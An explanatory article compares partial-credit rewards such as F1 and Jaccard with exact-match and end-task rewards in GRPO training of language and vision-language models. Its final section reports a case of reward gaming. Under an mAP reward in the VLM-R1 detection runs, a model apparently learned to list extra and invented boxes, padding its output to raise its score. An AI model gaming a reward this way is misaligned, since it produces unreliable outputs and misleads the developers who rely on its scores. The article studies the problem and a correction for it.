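# Rewarding partly correct structured outputs: precision and recall rewards versus end-task rewards in reinforcement learning

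## Structured outputs, matched items and two kinds of reward

A structured output is text that a program can split into parts and check, such as a list of boxes, a database query or a record with named fields. Language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text, write such outputs one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often train both kinds of model by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a program scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A single number is simple to score because it is either right or wrong. If the output is a list of ten boxes and eight are right, the developer has to decide whether to give partial credit, and how much.

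A structured output is made up of items that a program can compare one by one with a reference, the annotated correct output. When a vision-language model finds the cars in a street photograph, it writes four numbers for each car, the pixel positions of the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box, and each box is an item. A language model with access to outside software might answer a question about the weather with a tool call, say `get_weather(city="Lyon", unit="celsius")`, where the items are the tool's name and each of its arguments. Another model reads "Maria Keller joined Novatec as chief engineer in March 2021" and fills in a record in JSON, a common text format for named fields: `{"person": "Maria Keller", "employer": "Novatec", "role": "chief engineer", "start": "2021-03"}`. Each field of the record is an item.

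If each letter stands for an item, the reference might be {A, B, C, D}, and a model might answer the same prompt four times with {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, C, D, E, F}. None of the four matches the reference exactly. Most people would still call some of them better than others, though they might not agree on which is best.

### From a score to an update

The simplest score comes from a verification function that returns a fixed positive number if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, named training with this reward "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The function replaces a reward model, which is a second neural network trained to predict which outputs people prefer.

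Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for training a model on such scores ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). It first samples a group of outputs to one prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 per question when it trained its reasoning model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) sampled eight in *Perception-R1* for tasks such as finding objects in images. A program then gives each output a numerical reward, $r_i$.

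Next comes the advantage, which measures how far an output's reward lies above or below the average of its group. For a group of $G$ outputs,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and std is their standard deviation. The raw reward would be a poor guide, since 0.8 may be excellent on a hard prompt and disappointing on an easy one. What matters, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain, is whether the model's choice brought more than its choices typically bring from the same starting point. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains a separate network called a critic to estimate that typical value. GRPO uses the group average instead. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, so dropping it roughly halves the memory that training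 needs, by the account of Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*.

The last step changes the model's weights. Outputs with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so. The algorithm tracks the ratio

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

which is the probability of output $o_i$ to prompt $q$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the version that produced the sample. For each output, training then maximizes

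$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

averaged over the group, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model. The clipping keeps single updates small. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value that Jayadas and colleagues use, an output with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% more probable than when the model wrote it. (Some versions, including the one in *Perception-R1*, compute the ratio token by token.) Every token of an output gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

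Exact match gives a sample 1 for the complete correct set and 0 for anything else, so all four samples get 0. The average is also 0, so no sample differs from it and every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, and implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing about the task from this zero-variance group, although one of the four answers contained everything in the reference. Four correct answers would have had the same effect. Zero-variance groups are common when prompts are far too hard or far too easy for the model.

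### Matching and counting

To tell the four samples apart, a program has to count. Before it can count, it has to settle which predicted item belongs to which reference item. With letters that is trivial. With boxes it isn't, because a predicted box almost never coincides with the reference box to the pixel. The usual measure of closeness is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that the two boxes share}}{\text{area that they cover together}}$$

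It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical ones.

The pairing is normally one to one, so a model can't earn credit twice by reporting the same car twice. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) built a detector around this rule in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. Each reference object is matched to exactly one prediction, the order of the predictions doesn't matter, and any unmatched prediction should be labelled "no object". When the pairing is used to compute a reward, an unmatched prediction counts as wrong.

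A program can match boxes greedily by repeatedly pairing the unmatched predicted and reference boxes with the highest IoU. This is quick but can miss a better overall matching. For example, suppose two reference boxes, each 10 pixels wide, start at pixels 0 and 3 of the same row, and two predicted boxes of the same size start at 2 and 5. Greedy matching first pairs the prediction at 2 with the reference at 3, which have an IoU of 9/11, or 0.82. It then has to pair the other two boxes, whose IoU is only 0.33. If a correct detection requires an IoU of at least 0.5, one prediction counts as correct and the other as wrong. Pairing the prediction at 2 with the reference at 0, and the prediction at 5 with the reference at 3, gives each pair an IoU of 0.67, so both predictions count as correct.

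The Hungarian algorithm avoids the mistake by finding the one-to-one pairing with the best total over all pairs. Carion and colleagues use it to train their detector, and Yu and colleagues run it inside the reward. *VisionReasoner* (2025), a system for several visual tasks, also runs it inside the reward, and its score for each pair combines an IoU test with the distances between box coordinates and between points.

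After matching, three counts describe the output. True positives (TP) are predicted items with a correct partner in the reference. False positives (FP) are predicted items without one, and false negatives (FN) are reference items that the model missed. From these come precision, the share of predicted items that are correct, and recall, the share of reference items that the model found:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

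Both measures come from the study of search engines, and *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), a textbook chapter, explains why neither will do alone. A search engine that returns every document in the collection has a recall of 1. Taking the ordinary average of precision and recall doesn't help much, since that search engine would still score about 50%. The F1 score therefore uses the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

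$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

If one document in 10,000 is relevant, returning every document gives an F1 of 0.02%. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, and a more general version has a parameter for tasks where misses are worse than extras, or the reverse. Plain accuracy is of little use here because it counts the items that the model correctly left out, and that number isn't well defined for boxes in a photograph.

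A close relative of F1 is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

IoU is the Jaccard index $J$ computed with areas instead of counts, which is why some papers call both IoU. For example, *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an "IoU" reward on sets of category labels, which gives partial credit for a partly correct set where a binary reward would give none. Since $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$, $F_1$ and $J$ always rank outputs in the same order, though the gaps between the outputs' scores differ.

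For the four samples the counts and scores are as follows.

| Output | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | F1 | Advantage from F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | −1.46 |
| {A, B, C} | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.857 | +1.27 |
| {A, B, C, E} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.750 | −0.26 |
| {A, B, C, D, E, F} | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.800 | +0.45 |

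The average F1 is 0.768 and the standard deviation is 0.070, so {A, B} gets an advantage of (0.667 − 0.768)/0.070, or about −1.46. Exact match gave this group no signal, but F1 pushes the model toward {A, B, C}, more weakly toward the long list, and away from {A, B}. The standard deviation here divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, mentions that conventions differ. Dividing by $G - 1$ instead shrinks all four advantages by about 13% and keeps their order.

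Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small score differences into large advantages. The four F1 scores lie within 0.19 of one another, yet the advantages run from −1.46 to +1.27. The advantages would be the same if the score differences were a tenth as large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a bias toward prompts whose outputs vary little in correctness, and some researchers leave out the division for that reason. According to the book, the drawback of leaving it out is that prompts with a few correct answers among many failures count for less, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

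Recall alone would have ranked the long list first, with an advantage of +1.41, and would have given {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, E} exactly 0 each, because recall doesn't penalize the superfluous E. Precision alone would give {A, B} and {A, B, C} the same score of 1, so the model would get no extra reward for finding C.

The choice of denominator can introduce the same imbalance without making it obvious. *Perception-R1*'s general reward formula divides the sum of the pair scores by the number of predicted objects. On its own, this reward behaves like precision, so a model could score well by predicting only one box that is likely to be correct. For object detection, Yu and colleagues add an F1-based reward for the number of objects and a penalty for missed objects.

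### Sparse, dense, end-task and format rewards

Exact match is a sparse reward because it gives a reward only when the whole output is right. F1 and Jaccard overlap are dense rewards that give the whole output a graded score, with credit for its correct parts.

Some sparse rewards are computed without checking the individual items. An end-task reward, for instance, depends on the result the output leads to, such as the rows a database returns when it runs the model's query. It can differ sharply from exact match and F1. Suppose the letters are columns of a database, and a second program needs A, B, C and D to answer a question and ignores any others. Of the four outputs, only {A, B, C, D, E, F} lets the program succeed. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.58 for each of the first three outputs and +1.73 for the last. The output with the highest F1 now gets a reward of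 0. So partial credit can change which answer is best for the model to give, as well as how fast it learns.

A format reward is given for output that a program can parse or that follows a template, whatever its content. DeepSeek rewarded its model for putting its reasoning between designated tags and added this reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. Yu and colleagues give +1 for correct format and −1 for incorrect format. Jayadas and colleagues, who train a model to answer questions with a search tool, tried including format in one of their F1 rewards. An answer that shares no word with the reference gets 0.1 if its format is valid and 0 if it isn't, while an answer with any overlap gets its F1.

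A format reward matters only if some outputs in a group earn it and others don't. If all four samples parse, each gets the same bonus, and subtracting the group average removes it. Suppose instead that the long list lacks its closing bracket and the developer combines exact match with a format reward of 1. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and 0. The three shorter lists get +0.58 each and the long one gets −1.73, so the model can learn only to close its brackets from this group.

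Researchers use the word "dense" in several senses. Jayadas and colleagues order their rewards from sparse to dense, starting with exact match and ending with an F1 score on the words of the answer. That is the sense used here. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, by Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), a dense reward is the continuous score of a learned reward model. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) applies the term to rewards for intermediate steps of a solution. One way to compute these is to have the model continue from a step several times and check how the continuations turn out.

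Scores of that last kind are called step rewards below. They address the separate problem of which part of a long output deserves the credit. An F1 reward does not solve this problem, because it compares every item with the reference but reduces the results to one number that all tokens share. In {A, B, C, E}, the three correct items get the same −0.26 as the wrong one.

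## What partial credit does to learning, and how it can change the best answer

Exact match gives a model nothing to learn from until at least one sample in a group is entirely right. With many items that can take a long time, and a short calculation shows how long. Suppose the model gets each of $n$ items right with probability $q$, independently of the others. The whole output is then right with probability $p = q^n$, and all $G$ samples in a group fail with probability

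$$(1-p)^G = (1-q^n)^G$$

For outputs of 20 items and groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance of getting one item right | Chance that all 20 are right | Groups in which all eight samples fail | Group size for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 3% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 12.2% | 35% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 91% | 60 |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 99.4% | about 870 |

A model with a per-item accuracy of 0.7 gets most of each output right, yet exact match would leave over 99% of its groups without a signal. Sampling more outputs per prompt would help, but it takes a lot of compute. A reward equal to the share of correct items would rarely leave a group tied, because at both 0.9 and 0.7, the chance that all eight samples have the same number of correct items is below one in 10,000.

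Errors in real outputs are rarely independent. An output with one wrong item often has several, so fully correct outputs are more common than $q^n$ suggests. The table therefore probably overstates the problem for a given error rate, though the steepness is real.

### Learning a rare output

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured the effect on learning in a task small enough to control. The model had to produce one exact line, the film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. The sparse reward was 1 if the line appeared in the output, less a penalty for extra text, and 0 if it didn't. The dense reward was

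$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $D$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the line, and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two. The table gives the share of outputs that contained the line.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
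| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Partial credit mattered only in the middle of this range. Qwen2-7B produced the line about once in 28 tries, and after some 40 training steps without visible progress the sparse reward was enough. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behavior that it almost never showed before. Their results also put a limit on that: every model that started at 0.00%, including several that they had first trained away from the line, ended at 0.00% under both rewards. (Puzzle experiments in a later section also turn on the starting success rate.)

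The dense reward also had a drawback. After supervised training raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to 14%, reinforcement learning with the sparse reward brought it to 98.7%, while the dense reward led to a lower rate. The researchers suspect that edit distance gives too little extra reward for the exact line over a close approximation. Under the formula, an output with "was" in place of "is" needs two edits in 69 characters, so it gets a reward of 0.97. Correcting the word adds only 0.03, which is easily lost among larger differences within a group.

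A second experiment used a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of integers satisfy an equation. The answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward, and 92.2% after training with a dense one. This dense reward gave credit for individual steps. Another model checked each finished solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The weights increase because, with equal weights, the model might learn to complete three steps and stop. The correct answer earned 1, and 118, which results from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6.

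The researchers first trained one version of the model away from the correct answer. It never solved the problem, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, which they interpret as the model relearning the intermediate steps. That may be right, but 0.6 is both the sum of the five weights and the reward for answering 118, so a model could settle at that reward without ever being correct. Clay and colleagues measured the 92.2% on the same problem they had written the reward for, so the result shows that partial credit can lead a model to a rare solution when someone already knows how to reach it.

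### F1 against exact match in a search agent

Jayadas and colleagues ran a comparison closer to ordinary training. They trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions that often need several linked searches. The rewards they compared were exact match, F1 on the words of the answer, and the version of F1 that gives 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer. They ran the training three times with each reward, using different random seeds.

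Within the first 180 steps, the exact-match runs reached an average of 27.1% exactly correct answers across seven question sets, while the two F1 versions reached 30.5% and 30.7%. The untrained model scored 9.2%. Exact match came last at all three seeds, even though it rewarded only exactly correct answers. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would have a 1/27 chance, or about 4%, of coming last at all three. The ranking is less certain after longer training, because the exact-match run at one seed recovered late and passed one of the F1 versions.

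The researchers suspect zero-variance groups, but they didn't record the variance of rewards within groups. They also point out that groups larger than their five samples might have been a better remedy. Their other measurements suggest that the exact-match model's main weakness was failing to finish. On questions that need several searches, 22.8% of its attempts ended without an answer, against 12.7% with F1 and 5.0% with F1 and the format floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match model was right most often (38.6%, against 37.8% with F1 and 34.1% with F1 and the format floor). Partial credit may have helped mainly by encouraging the model to give an answer, since a wrong answer can earn some reward under F1 if it shares a word with the reference, whereas exact match gives 0 both to a wrong answer and to an attempt that runs out of space.

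That effect doesn't seem dependable. Jayadas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with models with at least 3 billion parameters, in which plain F1 did worse than exact match because the model stopped giving final answers. They don't know what determines whether this happens.

### Groups with a signal, and what the signal teaches

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) did count the groups. In their task, a small model rewrites a user's question as a search query, and the reward depends largely on which passages the search returns. Before training, they sampled eight rewrites per question, ran each search once and scored the same results with every reward, so only the reward differed.

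The binary reward depends on whether a passage containing the answer is among the top results. A stepped reward, taken from an earlier system, assigns a score to each range of recall. The researchers' own dense retrieval reward increases as the answer passages rank higher. The last version adds a rubric, a weighted checklist applied by another language model. The researchers derived the rubric from experts' judgments of about 100 rewrites.

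| Reward | Groups whose rewards differ | Answer in top 3 after training | Answer in top 10 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (question sent unchanged) | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Stepped | 17.5% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Dense, retrieval only | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Dense with rubric | 44–45% | 73.6–74.0% | 83.9% |

A denser reward produced six times as many usable groups as the binary reward and improved results at the top three by four points. But the trained rewriter still only matched the original question there, and it did slightly worse at the top ten. Rewriting beat the original question only with the rubric. The rubric added just three points or so to the share of usable groups, so the gain came from what the reward measured rather than from its density.

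Two details may help explain the disappointing result of density alone. First, Bansal and colleagues give the chance of a zero-variance group under a binary reward as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which counts groups where every sample succeeds as well as groups where every sample fails. They emphasize the failures, noting that with $p = 0.1$ and eight samples, 43% of groups carry no signal. But in their data only 18% of groups failed throughout. If that figure describes the same groups as the table, about 75% must have succeeded throughout, so much of the added signal probably came from questions the rewriter could already handle. Second, the dense retrieval reward shrinks when a rewrite drops words or names from the question, so a rewrite that copies the question avoids this penalty. The model's top-three scores were close to those of the unchanged question, which would fit a model that had learned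 mostly to copy.

### Why the shaping theorem doesn't cover a graded score

In reinforcement learning, adding rewards for progress is called reward shaping, and it can produce unintended behavior. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

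Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Take any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state of the task. For each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. Every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is then also optimal without it, and the reverse holds as well. The cyclist would gain by approaching the goal and lose as much by turning back, so a full circle would bring nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary: any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, goes through the proof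 and notes that the potential of the final state must be 0 when there is no discounting.

That condition is the important one for structured outputs. When a language model writes, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each new token is a move. Without discounting, the extra rewards over an output of $N$ tokens add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

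because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt. The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on what the model wrote, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can change the best policy. In his example, one final state brings a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other brings 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the worthless state now wins by 1,000 to 110. His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

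An F1 score on a finished output acts as a nonzero final potential, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but every sample for a prompt would then get the same total extra reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$, which GRPO would subtract along with the group average. Shaping that satisfies the theorem therefore has no effect on an algorithm that uses only the total reward of each output.

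A model that can work out the reference has the same best answer under F1 and exact match, because the reference scores 1 under both. The best answers can differ only when the model can't work out the reference.

### Three candidates, one of them true

Suppose a blurred form names three people, A, B and C, and exactly one of them signed it. The model has to list who signed. The best possible estimate from the legible parts is a probability of 0.4 for A and 0.3 each for B and C. The table shows how four answers score on average. The last column is the share of the three people that the answer correctly includes or leaves out.

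| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Jaccard | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.667** |
| {A} | **0.4** | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.6 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0.467 | 0.35 | 0.467 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | **0.5** | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Under exact match, the best policy is to name only A, which is right 40% of the time. Listing all three people always gives one true positive and two false positives, for an F1 of 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. This is the highest expected F1 of any answer, even though the full list is never exactly right. If the score is the share of correct decisions, the best answer is an empty list, because each of the three people probably didn't sign.

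F1 and Jaccard overlap always rank outputs the same way against a single reference. Their rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several possible references, because the average depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. In the table, Jaccard favors naming A alone.

Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) study the general problem in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*. The most probable complete answer has the highest expected exact match, but a different answer can have the highest expected F1. They also prove that choosing the answer with the highest expected share of correct decisions can lower expected F1 by up to 0.5 compared with the best answer for F1. The signatories example reaches that limit, since the empty list has an F1 of 0 and another answer has an expected F1 of 0.5.

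Maximizing each of the three scores also requires different information, according to *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020). Getting the most decisions right requires only the probability of each item. Exact match requires the most probable combination. F1 lies in between and in general requires the probabilities of pairs of items.

Averaged over many prompts, GRPO follows expected reward only if the developer leaves out the division by the standard deviation. If half the samples in each group are {A} and half are {A, B}, the division gives the better half an advantage of +1 and the worse half −1, however large the gap in reward. {A} is better on 40% of prompts and {A, B} on 30%, while both score 0 on the rest. Training would therefore push toward {A}, although {A, B} has the higher expected F1. Between {A} and {A, B, C}, the longer list is better on 60% of prompts,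 so training would push toward the longer list, which also has the higher expected F1.

Whether the long list is a bad answer depends on how it will be used. A clerk who will phone the signatory might find three names useful if one of them is right, but a program that sends a contract to everyone on the list should be given only one name, or none.

### Half the achievable F1

How uncertain can an item be and still be worth listing? For a reference with a known number of items $a$, the answer takes one line of algebra. If a list has $k$ items, of which $S$ are correct on average, its expected F1 is $2S/(k+a)$. Adding an item that is correct with probability $s$ changes this to $2(S+s)/(k+1+a)$, which is an improvement exactly when

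$$s > \frac{S}{k+a}$$

The right-hand side is half the list's existing F1. In the example, {A, B} has an expected F1 of 0.467, so C is worth adding if its probability is above 0.233.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general rule. If a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that items given a probability of 0.3 are correct 30% of the time, the best policy is to include every item whose probability is at least half the highest achievable F1. For the signatories, the highest achievable F1 is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.25 and all three people pass.

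Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5. A model that maximizes F1 will therefore often include items that are more likely wrong than right. The threshold also falls with the quality of the model. If the best achievable F1 is 0.9, an item needs a probability of 0.45, but if it is 0.4, then 0.2 is enough. The incentive to guess is strongest for weak models and hard prompts, and it fades as the model improves. (A reward that charges a fixed amount for each miss and each extra has a fixed threshold, as the section on crowded scenes works out.)

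In the extreme case, where the classifier has no information that separates one item from another, the best policy is to include everything. Lipton and colleagues found a version of this when they assigned subject headings to medical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 headings. When they averaged F1 over headings, the optimal thresholds made the classifier frequently predict rare headings about which it had no useful information, behavior they call far from desirable.

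The half-F1 rule holds only under certain conditions. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that no classifier beats a threshold on the true probabilities when F1 is computed over a whole population of cases. A reward, however, scores one output at a time, and the number of items in the reference may vary with which items are true. Lipton and colleagues extend their result to such cases by weighting each item's probability according to the size of the reference. Waegeman and colleagues show that methods using only each item's own probability can fall far short of the best expected F1 in these cases. A language model also writes its items one after another, and nothing ensures that its choices reflect calibrated probabilities. The rule therefore shows which way the reward pushes a model, but experiments are needed to measure how far the model moves.

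### The price of a dense reward

Dense rewards can also take a lot of compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* reports 1,668 training runs on six small models, most of them on mathematics problems. Its main dense reward is a step reward computed from continuations of partial solutions, usually four from each of five cut points. Each segment's reward depends on whether it raises or lowers the share of continuations that reach the correct answer.

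After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with this step reward than with ordinary GRPO on final answers. But the continuations took 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, training made 584 updates with ordinary GRPO and 50 with the step reward, and the step reward ended 14.3 points behind. The gap was smaller at equal training time, 7.8 points, because a trainer can generate continuations in large batches and does not train on them. With one continuation per cut instead of four, the step reward was 6.8 points behind at equal tokens.

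Item matching doesn't have these deficits. An F1 reward needs no continuations, and pairing a few dozen items takes a tiny fraction of the time the model needed to write them. For the same outputs, training with F1 therefore takes practically as long as training with exact match. A difference can arise later if one reward leads the model to write longer outputs, as F1 might by encouraging longer lists. But in the search agent that Jayadas and colleagues trained, tokens per question fell from 6,435 to 3,694 in the one full-length F1 run, while the exact-match run with the same seed ended near its starting length.

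The study also tested a step reward that needs no continuations. A small predictor, refitted during training, used the model's internal activations to estimate how promising each partial solution was. At equal tokens, one version of this reward finished 0.4 points behind ordinary GRPO and the other finished 0.7 points ahead, while at equal training time both were slightly behind. Avoiding the extra sampling therefore removed the large deficit but produced little gain. These results are still only weak evidence about F1, because the experiments redistributed credit within a solution and kept the same right-or-wrong score for the final answer.

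The researchers also tried training only on prompts that the model was predicted to solve about half the time. At the standard learning rate, this reduced the share of zero-variance groups, raising the share with both right and wrong answers by 8 to 19 points in every setting. But on the main pool of problems, accuracy rose significantly for only two of the six models, and the gains did not come in the settings where mixed groups increased most. Whether the model was likely to fail on most of the candidate prompts was a better guide, correctly predicting the outcome in five of six tests planned in advance.

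## Object detection: an average-precision reward that paid for extra boxes

Under an F1 reward, listing an uncertain item raises the expected reward if the item's probability of being correct is more than half the achievable F1. If a reward doesn't penalize wrong items, that threshold drops to zero and every guess is worth including. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found such a reward in their own object detection training runs and reported its results alongside those of a corrected version.

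Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, using GRPO with eight samples per prompt. Each prompt names targets, such as "tennis racket" and "volleyball on the beach", and the model answers with a JSON list of boxes and labels. The training images come from the Description Detection Dataset (D³), which pairs pictures with free-text descriptions. The researchers added one to three descriptions from other images to the prompts, so some of the named targets are not in the picture.

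The same paper covers an easier task, in which the model draws one box around one described object. The reward is the IoU of that box plus a format reward, and it didn't need to be modified. After 600 steps, accuracy on a test set that requires reasoning about the scene had risen from 56.5% to 63.1%, while SFT on the same data lowered it to 54.8%. The reward doesn't have to penalize extra boxes in this task, as it does when the model outputs a list, because the model must give exactly one.

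### How average precision scores a list

For detection, the researchers first used the field's standard test score as the reward. Average precision, or AP, assumes that the detector gives each box a confidence score. A program sorts one category's boxes by confidence, then goes down the list and calculates precision and recall after each box. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages AP over categories. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 object categories, mAP also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as NeuroBench's *COCO mAP* explains. AP50 uses only the 0.50 threshold. Rare categories count as much as common ones in mAP. In an example from jss367's *What do these different AP values mean*, ten dogs have the same influence as a thousand cats.

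The language model gives no confidences, so the researchers assigned a confidence of 1 to every box. The official COCO code then keeps the tied boxes in their original order. Suppose a photograph contains three dogs, and the model lists three correct boxes followed by nine wrong ones. Recall reaches 1 before precision starts to fall, so AP is 1, even though precision for the whole list is only 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. If the nine wrong boxes came first, AP would be 0.25. Om AI Lab, the group behind VLM-R1, also says in a blog post that mAP hardly penalizes surplus boxes and that a model can exploit this.

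Boxes for absent targets do not lower the reward, wherever they appear in the list. According to comments in a copy of the COCO code hosted by Hugging Face, precision is set to −1 for categories with no objects in the reference, and the average skips them. The reward was computed one image at a time, so this applies to any category missing from that image. Suppose the prompt asks for dogs, bicycles and umbrellas, and the photograph contains only one dog. A model that boxes the dog and invents three bicycles and two umbrellas gets an mAP of 1, although its F1 would be 0.29.

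A box may earn credit if the target is in the image, and the code ignores the box otherwise, so naming a category never lowers the reward. The best policy is to draw boxes for everything in the prompt, including the descriptions the researchers had mixed in from other images.

### Training on the metric lowered the metric

Shen and colleagues tested their models on COCO photographs, leaving out categories with more than ten boxes, and named all 80 categories in every prompt. They also used OVDEval, a benchmark with harder descriptions. It uses a modified AP because redundant boxes inflate ordinary AP. Precision and recall in the table come from greedy matching with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

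| Training | COCO mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| AP50 reward | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Corrected reward | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training on mAP left the model with a lower mAP than it started with. This can happen because the reward is computed on one image, while the test pools the whole collection. All 80 categories have reference boxes somewhere in that collection, so a box for a nonexistent bicycle counts as a false positive in the test. Listing wrong boxes last doesn't help in the test either, because when confidences are tied, the wrong boxes from one image rank ahead of the correct boxes from the next. Recall also fell slightly, so the model didn't find more objects with any extra boxes it drew.

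The outputs also grew longer. Hugging Face's *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), a set of experiment notes by the same team, reports that the average output in a basic run with the mAP reward grew from 140 to 241 tokens, compared with 192 after SFT. The number of outputs with 3,000 tokens or more, which the averages exclude, rose from 281 to 534. The team suspected that the model was writing more boxes to raise its reward. In VLM-R1, length grew most under the AP50 reward without the drift penalty, which keeps a model close to its original answers. One example output repeats boxes with identical coordinates, some correct and some wrong, and still gets a fairly high mAP.

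The table has only one result per reward, and the team's figures are inconsistent. The paper's text gives a precision of 57.6 for the corrected reward, but its table gives 67.3. Om AI Lab's blog post says the correction raised mAP from 11.4 to 18.8, a smaller gain than in the table but still over seven points, so the correction does seem to improve mAP. The choice of training data mattered about as much. A model trained on COCO's own images instead of D³ reached an mAP of only 12.6.

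### Multiplying by a count

The correction multiplies mAP by a factor that depends on the number of boxes:

$$r = \min\left(1,\ \frac{L_{\text{ref}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right)\cdot \text{mAP}$$

where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of boxes in the reference and $L_{\text{pred}}$ the number that the model lists. With three true boxes, twelve predicted ones and an mAP of 0.6, the factor is 3/12 and the reward is 0.15. The model that found one dog and invented five other objects now gets 1/6 instead of 1.

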